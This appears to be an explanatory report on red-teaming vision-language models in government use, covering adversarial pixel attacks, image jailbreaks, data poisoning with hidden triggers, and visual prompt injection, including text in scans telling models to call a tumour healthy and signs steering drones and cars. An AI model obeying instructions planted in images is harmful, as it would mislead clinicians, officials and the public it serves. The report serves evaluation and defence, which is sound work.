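# Red-teaming and adversarial evaluation of vision-language models used by government agencies

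## Vision-language models in government work and how they are attacked

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and either produces text or matches images to text. Government agencies use or plan to use VLMs to read scanned documents, assess disaster damage and do other work that would otherwise require staff to look through many images. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that they can find its faults before someone else exploits them. It is hard for an agency to decide how much of this testing is enough before a system goes into use, and who should run or check it.

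### How a VLM turns a picture into an answer

Most VLMs that answer in text have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its visual content. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches along with the user's question and writes its answer piece by piece. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) writes the encoder's output for an image $x$ as $V = E(x)$ and the projector's output as $Z = P(V)$. The language model receives $Z$ joined to the vectors of the question. The experiments in that paper trained only the projector, so a fairly small addition can let a text-only model process images.

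The language model takes in the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings", a token being a word or a piece of one. This matters for security because the design has no separate channel for instructions, so patches from a stranger's photograph enter the same sequence as the agency's own instructions. Developers can train a model to tend to give pictures less authority, but testers have to measure how strong that tendency is.

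CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, belongs to a simpler family that writes nothing. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it scores how well a picture fits a caption by the cosine of the angle between their two vectors:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

To sort aerial photographs with CLIP, a user supplies labels such as "intact roof" and "collapsed roof", and CLIP picks the label with the highest score for each photograph. Its errors are limited to wrong matches, whereas a conversational model can also invent a paragraph or follow an instruction it finds in the picture. But LLaVA, an open conversational model, uses CLIP as its image encoder (*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, 2025), so a weakness in CLIP may carry over into models that look quite different to the user.

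### Where agencies use them

The best-documented case is Extract, a tool that helps English councils turn planning rules held in scanned PDFs and old paper maps into data. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) built it with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government software team, and it uses Google DeepMind's Gemini. MHCLG's *Extract* (2025) explains that a language model pulls dates, locations and decisions out of the scan. VLMs then work with ordinary image-processing software and Meta's Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects, to trace the boundary drawn on the map. Finally, the tool positions the shape by matching road junctions and building corners to a modern map. Every planning authority in England gained access in June 2026, and MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) reports 50 authorities using it and more than 1,000 documents processed,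 mostly orders protecting trees. Officers check and correct everything before they export it.

Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils are still trialling a second planning tool, which drafts assessments of householder applications (such as extensions and loft conversions) and is intended to halve the time they take. According to Google DeepMind (2026), which helped to build it, the planning officer reviews every line and keeps the power to approve or reject. Google's *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision* calls the results so far "early and experimental" and says national availability is planned from 2027.

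The United Nations Satellite Centre, whose maps governments use, assesses building damage with a model that analyzes satellite images. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the system gave preliminary damage scores to over 385,000 buildings. UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation office that leads the project, reports similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 against maps that analysts made by hand, where 1 means identical. The model mainly detects severe damage and destruction. UN Global Pulse does not describe it as a VLM, but its image input has the same weak points as a VLM's.

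The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) lists one pilot in its AI inventory that screens digitised records for personal information and others that write descriptions of the records. NARA does not say whether these pilots use VLMs. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines a pilot as a use that an agency has already deployed in a limited capacity. The same guidance exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory, so the public lists leave out much of the government's image analysis.

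### Five ways to make a VLM fail

Vision-language models can fail without an attacker when image quality is poor, a problem testers call natural degradation. Smoke can obscure a burnt street, or a shaking drone can blur the picture. If a clerk in 1974 filed the third carbon copy of a tree protection order, the model may read a faint 3 as an 8 and get the year wrong. Natural degradation is probably by far the most common problem for an archive of old paper.

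Calculated pixel changes are deliberate. The attacker searches for a perturbation $\delta$, a small change to the pixels, that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the right answer, $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any single pixel. Random noise of the same size usually does much less harm because its effects largely cancel out, whereas the calculated changes all push the model towards the error. An analyst might see an ordinary photograph of a collapsed school while the model labels the school intact.

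Visual prompt injection places text or other content in an image so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a planning drawing could include a line of pale print in its margin instructing any software that processes it to report no conflict with policy. An officer could upload the drawing in good faith and may never notice the line. Much of Extract's value comes from its ability to read even handwritten annotations on old documents, and injection relies on the same kind of ability.

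In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the model's safety training should prevent. Pictures help because a filter that checks typed words may miss the same words inside an image, and because safety training on text does not always carry over to images. *REVEAL* (Jindal and Deshpande, 2025) shows a text-only model refusing to help with growing poppies and a multimodal model helping when the request came with a picture. For an agency, the obvious risk is a public chatbot that accepts photographs.

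An attacker can poison the training data before the agency starts using the model, adding examples that teach it a hidden rule, for instance that any roof with a certain painted mark is undamaged. The fault is very hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally until the mark appears, and testers do not know what to look for. The attacker does not have to go through the original developer. The UN damage tool lets analysts label a sample of buildings and retrain the model for one disaster site, so anyone who could alter those labels could skew the scores for that site. There is no sign that anyone has done so.

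### Writing a threat model

Few agencies face all five dangers equally. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change, and agencies use it to decide which tests to run first. The entries below are a rough illustration using the two English planning tools. Those for the householder tool are based on the assumption that the software processes the applicant's drawings as images.

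| | Extract | Householder tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts the image before the model | A council officer, from the council's own files | The applicant or the applicant's architect |
| What an attacker gains | A protected area with a plot missing from it | Planning permission, and the money it adds to a house |
| What an attacker knows | The suppliers' names, from official blog posts | The same, plus the council's published policies and past decisions |
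| What an attacker can change | An old record, given access to the files | Anything in the drawings before they go in |
| What stands in the way | An officer checks the output | An officer reviews the draft and decides |

For Extract, a sensible tester would therefore spend most of the budget on bad scans and odd maps. For the householder tool, injected text would be the top priority, because the applicant has a motive to manipulate the result and also makes the images. Trial and error against the council would be slow, since an applicant waits weeks for a single decision. But Gemini is on sale to the public, so an attacker could practise on a model close to the one the council uses. A threat model that counted only attempts against the live service would miss that practice.

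Academic test suites often assume a different attacker. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an automated red-teaming system for VLMs, defines the attacker's goal as maximising the expected value of $J(M(\pi(x)))$, where $x$ is a harmful request, $\pi$ is the software that disguises it using images and text, $M$ is the model under attack and $J$ is a score for how harmful the answer is. The attacker here is the user, who succeeds by getting the model to produce harmful text. That fits a public chatbot well, but a council could run such a suite in full and still not know whether a doctored drawing changes a recommendation.

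### Attempts, scores and access

Red-teaming is a search for failures, and good testers change course when something works. Adversarial evaluation measures how a system performs on inputs chosen to make it fail, using a fixed procedure and a score so that testers can compare two models, or the same model a year apart. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack caused the intended failure. This rate means little without the number of attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

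Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure. Jindal and Deshpande started from a written harm policy, found matching pictures on the web, and built conversations of five to seven turns that grew steadily more harmful. They ran about 950 of these on each of five models and counted the conversations with at least one harmful answer. GPT-4o graded the answers, acting as what is known as a judge model. Three in-house safety experts checked its verdicts, and agreement was above 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is fairly good evidence that the grading was sound. But GPT-4o also wrote the conversations and was one of the five models tested, where it showed the best balance between safety and usefulness. The experts' check of the grading doesn't show whether the conversations favored GPT-4o.

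Testers' options depend on their access to the model. Testers with white-box access have the model's weights and its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error, while those with black-box access can only send inputs and collect outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that attacks by calculated pixel changes typically need white-box access or an impractically large number of queries, while attacks that a person could read, such as words hidden in a picture, work with black-box access. Jindal and Deshpande add that white-box methods are impractical for evaluating proprietary systems. Attackers can partly get around this limit by calculating a picture on an open model and hoping that it also fools the closed one. Extract combines a closed model, Gemini, with Segment Anything Model, whose weights Meta has published. A black-box test that finds no successful attacks is weaker evidence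 than it looks, because it covers only the attacks that the testers had the resources to try.

The distinction between a model test and a system test matters at least as much. A model test covers the model alone, while a system test covers the deployed product with its prompts, filters, data and human operators. i.AI tested Extract as a chain of parts against real planning documents. Extract found all the expected text fields and got 94% of dates right. 90% of its traced boundaries reached an overlap score of 0.8. This score divides the area two shapes share by the total area they cover, so at 0.8 a fifth of the total lies outside the match. 82% of boundary centres fell within a tenth of the true shape's diameter, which is 50 metres for a conservation area 500 metres across. The team may have had good reasons to replace its original fixed limit of 15 metres during the experiment, but an outside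 checker would want to know them.

A single document has to pass all of these tests at once. If the errors were independent, about 69% of documents would pass the date, shape and position tests together. The errors are surely not independent, since one bad scan can cause errors in all three, but the figure is close to MHCLG's later report that around two thirds of cases needed only minor edits. These results concern honest documents. MHCLG describes a test set that paired old records with their correct modern data, and mentions none altered to mislead the tool.

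Just Security, in a critique of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), notes that people's tendency to defer to automated outputs is well documented and undercuts human review as a safeguard. A system test can check directly whether officers defer to the system's outputs by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.

### Why a public agency is not an ordinary customer

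Travellers at a border and homeowners who need planning permission cannot go elsewhere if they distrust the system an agency uses, as a shopper who distrusts a company's chatbot can. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department's immigration and border agencies use facial recognition extensively. Facial recognition is a different technology from a VLM, but the people subject to it have the same lack of choice. When an agency's system has an error rate that a retailer might accept, the errors affect people who never agreed to the risk.

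Many official decisions can also be appealed, and an appeal needs a record of the image, the instructions and the model version that produced the result. The English householder tool records its work at every step, which helps, but a model's written reasoning may not match what drove its answer. In the United States, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the official file, counts 3,611 federal AI systems. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning that their output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies report an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 and left the entry blank for 317. OMB required an answer only for fully deployed systems, so some of the blanks may be for systems not yet in use.

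Agencies also buy most of the AI they use. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that DHS had developed only 5% of its listed uses entirely in-house, and that 16% of the contracted ones came with information about the model's performance. An agency that buys a model this way usually has black-box access at best. Unless the contract gives it the right to test the model and notice of every update, it may be relying on test results for a version the supplier has since replaced.

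## A vulnerability score for CLIP

Agencies that buy a model with black-box access and little performance data would welcome a cheap test that produces a single score. Rashid and Rivas (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Model Safety*, proposed such a test for public missions, including disaster response, medical diagnostics and infrastructure management. They tried it on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Based on their results, CLIP can score 36 or 84, depending on a setting the user chooses.

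### How the score works

Rashid and Rivas had CLIP label 300 pictures from Caltech-256, a public collection of everyday objects and animals. They then added noise in steps of 0.01 and recorded the level at which each label changed. For one picture of a telephone, the label changed to soda can at 0.75. For one of an aeroplane, it changed to hot dog at 0.10. They used three kinds of noise: Gaussian, which shifts each pixel by a random and usually small amount; uniform, where every shift within a range is equally likely; and salt-and-pepper, which turns scattered pixels white or black.

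For each kind of noise, they averaged the levels at which the model failed on the images into a single "noise patch" and laid it over images they had not used in the search. This tested whether one ready-made pattern could fool the model on any image.

Their benchmark was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an old and simple way of calculating a harmful perturbation $\eta$:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

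Here $J$ is the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of that error with respect to $x$. FGSM changes every pixel value once, by the same amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases the error. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reproduces the best-known example, in which a shift of 0.007 changed a model's label for an image from panda (57.7% confidence) to gibbon (99.3%).

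The effect is easiest to see in a linear model that adds up its pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of the same size $w$. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has $n = 150{,}528$ values. If each value shifts by $\epsilon$ and every shift pushes the total the same way, the total moves by $n\epsilon w$. If the shifts have random signs, it typically moves by about $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon w$, which is 388 times less. Over short distances, real networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work.

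CLIP labelled 95.00% of the clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 67.54% with the Gaussian patch, 66.80% with salt-and-pepper, 66.56% with uniform noise and 9.35% under FGSM. Rashid and Rivas turn these figures into two impact scores and a weighted sum, the Vulnerability Score $V$:

$$N = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{noise}}}{A_0}\times 100, \qquad F = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A_0}\times 100, \qquad V = w_1 N + w_2 F$$

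$A_0$ is the accuracy on clean images, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1. The paper gives no value for $V$ and does not specify which noise accuracy to use. Using the average of the three noise accuracies, 66.97%, gives a noise impact $N$ of about 29.5. The FGSM impact $F$ is about 90.2.

### What the weights do

The table shows CLIP's score under three weightings, next to an invented model with a noise impact of 50 and an FGSM impact of 60. A higher score means the model is more vulnerable.

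| Weight on noise | CLIP | Invented model | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.1 | 59.0 | Invented model |
| 50% | 59.8 | 55.0 | Invented model |
| 90% | 35.6 | 51.0 | CLIP |

The ranking reverses when the weight on noise passes about 60%, although neither model has changed. Rashid and Rivas present the adjustable weights as an advantage, and in principle they are, because noise is a greater threat than attackers to an archive of faded carbon copies. But Rashid and Rivas don't derive weights for any mission, so a supplier could choose the ones that make its product look best, and an agency would have no grounds for objecting.

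The formula has another weakness when used to compare models. The noise patch comes from the levels at which the model itself fails. A more robust model would fail at higher levels, so it would be tested with a stronger patch and could end up with the same noise impact as a fragile one. Testers could avoid this by using the same patch on both. Dividing by $A_0$ also causes trouble, because a model that gives every picture the same label loses no accuracy under attack and gets a perfect score of 0.

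### Does it suit an agency's work?

The practical case for the method is decent. Noise tests need only the model's answers, so a council could run them on a closed model such as Gemini, and a small office could manage 300 pictures. Noise also occurs in real scans and drone footage. Rashid and Rivas's claim that FGSM takes a lot of computation is less convincing, because FGSM needs one gradient calculation per picture, while the telephone picture took 75 rounds of added noise. The advantage of noise tests is that they don't need access to the model's internals, but this applies to only half of the score, since the FGSM half needs gradients.

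The sample is thin. With 300 pictures spread over more than 250 classes, most classes have a single picture. If each noise figure rests on 300 images, its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{300}} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5 points either way, so the one-point spread between the three kinds of noise means very little. It is not even clear that 300 is the right number. 67.54% of 300 is 202.6 images, and none of the other noise or FGSM figures matches a whole number of images either.

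The choice of attack is a more serious problem. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns against using only FGSM, because its inventors never meant it as a strong attack, and asks testers to publish every setting. Rashid and Rivas do not state the $\epsilon$ they used, so readers cannot tell whether 9.35% reflects an invisible or an obvious change to the images, or whether the noise patches were of comparable size.

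The usual stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J)\big)$$

The attacker takes small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient at each one. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then returns any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original to within that limit. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) uses ten steps of PGD with an $\epsilon$ of 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The attack reduced CLIP's accuracy on Caltech-256 from 81.72% to 8.47%.

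Xing and colleagues also tested pictures closer to government work. Attacks cut CLIP's accuracy on satellite images of land use from 42.59% to 0.03%, and on tissue slides from 52.02% to 0.08%. The slides have only two possible labels, so CLIP was hardly better than chance even before the attack. An agency would learn more from that 52% than from any vulnerability score. Mild random noise raised accuracy on the satellite images to 53.24%, a noise impact of −25 in the Rashid and Rivas formula. Rashid and Rivas probably used much heavier noise, but the negative sign alone is a good reason not to apply results from pictures of telephones and penguins to satellite images.

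### Stronger attacks on models that answer in text

Many agencies now buy conversational models, which Rashid and Rivas did not test. Fox and colleagues ran white-box PGD attacks at six strengths, from 2/255 to 255/255, on two open conversational models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs. LLaVA answered 87.4% of the questions correctly on clean images, 79.0% at 8/255 and 51.4% at 255/255. Llama 3.2 Vision fell from 42.8% on clean images to 32.4% at 4/255, but was back up to 37.4% at 128/255.

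Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is in one sense more robust because it lost fewer points. This conclusion is doubtful because Meta reports 75.2% for the model on the full set of questions, so the setup was probably faulty, as Fox and colleagues suspect. An attacker with a larger allowance can always reuse the smaller perturbation, so accuracy should never recover as $\epsilon$ grows if the attack is competent. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some questions can be guessed without seeing the image, but a weak attack is the likelier explanation.

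Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give an idea of how weak Fox and colleagues' attack was. They tested the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions from the same collection. It answered 75.46% correctly on clean images and 26.34% after a 100-step attack at 8/255. They then ran attacks that steered the model away from several correct answers for each image, and repeated the process at higher numerical precision on the images it still answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 0%. The model size and scoring differ from those of Fox and colleagues, but hardly enough to explain results of 79%, 26% and 0% at the same nominal attack strength.

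Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to an attacked picture before the model processes it restores much of the lost accuracy, although an attacker with full knowledge of the defence can still bypass it. The Vulnerability Score doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts noise only as damage.

Attacks have also become faster. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), who work at or with the defence company Thales, attack only the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. Their untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original picture, and their targeted attack pulls it towards the output for another picture, so that a model describes a tank as an ambulance, for example. On Qwen2.5-VL, attacking the encoder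 took about 100 seconds per image, whereas an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

The evaluation used 1,000 random pairs of photographs and 50 steps per attack. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether two one-sentence descriptions matched. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Untargeted, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Targeted, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Targeted, $\epsilon = 0.20$ |
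|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Making a model give a wrong answer is evidently much easier than making it give a particular wrong answer. The difference matters to an agency because a smuggler may need only some misreading of an X-ray, while a planning applicant needs a specific error. The untargeted figures deserve some caution, partly because an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 is about 13/255, above the 4/255 or 8/255 that most testers use. Zini and colleagues also report no human check of the judge and no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the 93% may be harmless changes of wording that the judge counted as errors. They leave open whether an image computed using one of these models would fool another.

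### Scoring jailbreaks without attacking

A misread picture is not the only failure that people have tried to put a number on. Li, Chen and Ho, in *Retention Score*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, measure how well a model resists image-based jailbreaks without running any. An image generator produces many variants of a picture, and the VLM answers provocative prompts about each. A judge model then estimates the probability $p_{nt}$ that the answer is harmless and $p_t$ that it is toxic. The score for images is the average of

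$$g = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max(p_{nt} - p_t,\; 0)$$

so it runs from 0 to about 1.25, and higher is safer. This needs only black-box access, and Li and colleagues report that it takes as little as a thirtieth of the time of a real attack.

They also prove that, with enough generated samples, no perturbation with an overall length (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) below the score can make the judge rate the answer as more likely toxic than not. The guarantee covers only small changes. A length of 1.25, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, changes each value by 0.8/255, less than one brightness level. The attack they used for comparison allowed changes of 16/255, far outside the guarantee, so the score's practical value depends on how well it tracks real attacks.

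Across models, the score tracked attack success rates well. In the preprint *Retention Score* (2024), MiniGPT-4 averaged 0.58 and image attacks succeeded 42% of the time. InstructBLIP averaged 0.51 with a 50% success rate, and LLaVA averaged 0.24 with 58%. The pattern did not hold within LLaVA. Pictures of men had the lowest score of the four groups of faces tested, which should mean the highest risk, but attacks using them succeeded least often. LLaVA was the most resistant of the three models to text attacks, which succeeded 9.4% of the time against it and 84.5% of the time against InstructBLIP. An agency choosing between these two models would need to know whether its users can upload pictures.

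Li and colleagues also scored two commercial models of the time. Google's Gemini Pro Vision got 0.25 with its safety filter off and 1.19 at the lightest setting, while GPT-4V got 1.21. Most of Gemini's apparent safety therefore came from a filter that the customer can switch off, and a test of the model alone would miss the filter's effect. Because the researchers counted every blocked request as harmless, a model that refused every image would get the top score, so an agency would need to measure wrongful refusals separately.

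### Curves over several strengths

A robustness curve plots accuracy against the strength of the attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it as

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x) > \epsilon\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of test images and $d(x)$ is the smallest perturbation found that makes the model err on image $x$. In words, it is the share of images that survive at strength $\epsilon$. The idea is not new. Rashid and Rivas cite *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which uses such curves to compare 15 attacks and 16 defences because results at a few chosen strengths can mislead.

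Rashid and Rivas had already collected the data for a curve, because the noise level at which each picture fails is a $d(x)$ for noise. Of the five examples they print for Gaussian noise, three survive at a level of 0.3 and one survives at 0.6. If they had plotted all 300, an agency could have marked the noise level of its own scanners on the axis and read off the accuracy to expect. Instead, they averaged the levels into a patch, which doesn't preserve that information.

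Curves are most useful when they cross, because the ranking of the models then depends on the attack strength. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 image classifiers (none of them VLMs) and found that changing the strength reordered nearly all of them. Malik and colleagues compared a VLM, LLaVA, using its standard CLIP encoder with LLaVA using FARE, a version of CLIP that its developers had hardened by training it on attacked images. The standard encoder led by 75.46% to 67.10% on clean images but trailed by 28.40% to 40.94% at an attack strength of 4/255. The standard encoder would suit an archive that processes only its own scans, while an agency that accepts images from strangers would have reason to give up eight points on clean images for the hardened one.

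A curve is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. At 8/255, for example, the hardened encoder's accuracy was 35.72% under the single attack but 19.12% under the repeated one. Scionis and colleagues therefore run several attacks on every image and keep the smallest perturbation that works, which gives a lower curve that overstates robustness less. To rank models, they reduce the curves to a single index that measures the gap to the best model at every attack strength, so nobody has to choose weights. These curves don't cover instructions written into an image, because a line of text changes a few pixels by a lot and exceeds any small limit on $\epsilon$. An agency reading a supplier's curve should ask which attacks produced it, how many steps they ran, and what kinds of change they allowed.

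## Instructions hidden in medical images and on street signs

The attack that takes the least skill is to write an instruction where a model's camera or scanner will pick it up, and robustness curves don't measure it. Two experiments from 2025 tested this kind of visual prompt injection in settings close to public services. One added hidden text to scans of cancer patients, and the other showed signs to models that choose where a drone lands or when a car drives on.

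### A line of text beside a tumour

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images of 18 patients, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and stained tissue slides. Every image showed a clearly visible cancer confirmed by tissue examination. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core to describe each image, then repeated the request with an added instruction to call the organ healthy. They left out Gemini 1.5 because its safety filters blocked radiology images.

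The researchers typed the instruction into the request, printed it in the blank space around the scan, or printed it on a separate picture that the model received just before the scan. The printed versions used large clear letters, tiny letters, or dark grey letters on a nearly black background. A licensed physician then marked each answer that missed the cancer.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Detectable cancers lost |
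|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. If $m_0$ is the miss rate without injection and $m_1$ the rate with it, and if a cancer missed on the clean image stays missed, the attack costs the model this share of the cancers it would have found:

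$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the plain difference, $m_1 - m_0$, which is 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Reka Core looks safer on this measure only because it missed so many cancers without the attack.

Tiny and faint letters worked about as well as clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint letters were much less effective on the Claude models, where the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5. These comparisons are rough because the groups probably differ in their patients as well as their lettering. Judging by the number of runs, each patient's image seems to have appeared in only one style. Claude 3 also missed fewer cancers with faint injections than with none, which is hard to explain except by small and uneven groups.

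Every patient had cancer, so the experiment could not detect false alarms, and a model that reported a tumour in every picture would have had a perfect score. The experiment also assumes an attacker who can alter the image or the request on its way to the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest this could happen through an outside imaging provider, a malicious browser extension or an insider. The attacker could paint out the tumour instead, but typing a line in the margin is far easier and leaves the scan looking normal.

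A partly overlapping team has since tested both kinds of error on surgical video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) used 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a needle left in the patient. The team added a caption in the corner of the video that gave the wrong answer and was styled as the output of a detection system. When the caption stayed up for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. When it appeared only in the first of about 750 frames in a typical clip, o4-mini-high's accuracy fell to 44%.

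The attack also worked in reverse. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption reporting a bleed cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. These captions are false evidence more than instructions, and it may be harder to train a model to ignore them because real equipment readouts on the same screen are often reliable.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack text in the physical scene instead of the image file. The name stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a machine. The paper tests the attack on three systems in which a VLM makes the decision. In the first, a drone in an emergency has to choose the safer of two rooftops, and the attacker puts a sign on the dangerous one. The second, DriveLM, is a driving system that answers questions about six camera views before it chooses an action. The attacker's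 sign is meant to make it drive on or turn while people are crossing. The third, CloudTrack, follows a vehicle from the air by its description, and the attacker puts police lettering on a decoy car.

A sign with the right general message often fails, so Burbano and colleagues searched for better ones in two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases, software pasted each one into several pictures, and the results went back to the language model to guide its next proposal. This produced a list of about ten phrases. Then an optimiser chose the phrase and its colours together by solving

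$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the design of the sign, $g$ places it in image $I_i$, $p$ is the system's own prompt, $f$ is the model and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The optimiser tries a batch of designs, keeps the most successful, draws the next batch mostly from similar designs, and repeats. Because the sum runs over several images, a sign scores well only if it works from many views.

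The table gives the percentage of images on which the model produced the attacker's answer. The "new" images played no part in the search.

| Task | Model | No sign, new images | Sign, search images | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 8B | 21.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 8B | 15.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 |
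| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign and far more with one, probably because it is better at reading text. InternVL's driving result is weaker than it looks, because the model already gave the attacker's answer on a third of the new images without a sign, and the sign added only 18 points. The tracking result also needs careful interpretation, since a person looking down at a car with police lettering might well make the same mistake.

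Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed 6% of signs with tuned colours but poorly chosen words, and 26% of those with well-chosen words in plain colours. Tuning both raised the rate to 73%.

These tests used simulated scenes or street photographs with signs pasted in. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a simulator, where the view changed as the drone descended. The drone chose the safe roof in every run without a sign, but chose the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

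In the physical trials, a small robot car faced a second one blocking its way. The researchers put a printed sign on the obstacle or beside it, and varied the light and the positions. GPT-4o gave the order to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with it alongside. For InternVL the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. So the effect persists at short range with a printed sign, poor light and a cheap camera. The trials did not include a real drone or a full-sized car in traffic, and a sign on a distant roof would appear much smaller in the camera image.

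In their control condition, Burbano and colleagues removed the sign entirely instead of replacing it with a harmless one, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the mere presence of text. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) included such a harmless control in tests of models that plan for a robot arm sorting fruit and vegetables into baskets. A friendly but irrelevant note never caused the errors the researchers were looking for. Hostile notes, written without optimisation, succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes written as orders from an operator or a safety system succeeded most often, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked.

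### Why a noise test would miss these attacks

Written instructions need only black-box access, since they rely on the model's ordinary ability to read. Clusmann and colleagues used essentially one fixed instruction and no search. The CHAI search needs many answers from the target model, which anyone can buy from a commercial supplier, and it assumes that the attacker knows the system's prompt. Burbano and colleagues report that using the internals of an open model brought no significant gain.

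Text also works better across changes of view than a calculated pixel pattern, which depends on small values in exact places and can be destroyed by blur or a tilt of the camera. People design letters to stay legible from the side and in bad light. Tuning a sign on several images also helps. When Burbano and colleagues tuned a separate sign for each landing image, success rose to 84% on those images but dropped to 48% on new ones, compared with 71% for a sign tuned on many views.

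Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, measured the effect of viewpoint by photographing printed notes through smart glasses. Moving from a frontal view to a 45-degree angle lowered the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 37% to 29%. Distance mattered more for the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, where the rate fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 12% to 2% over the same distances.

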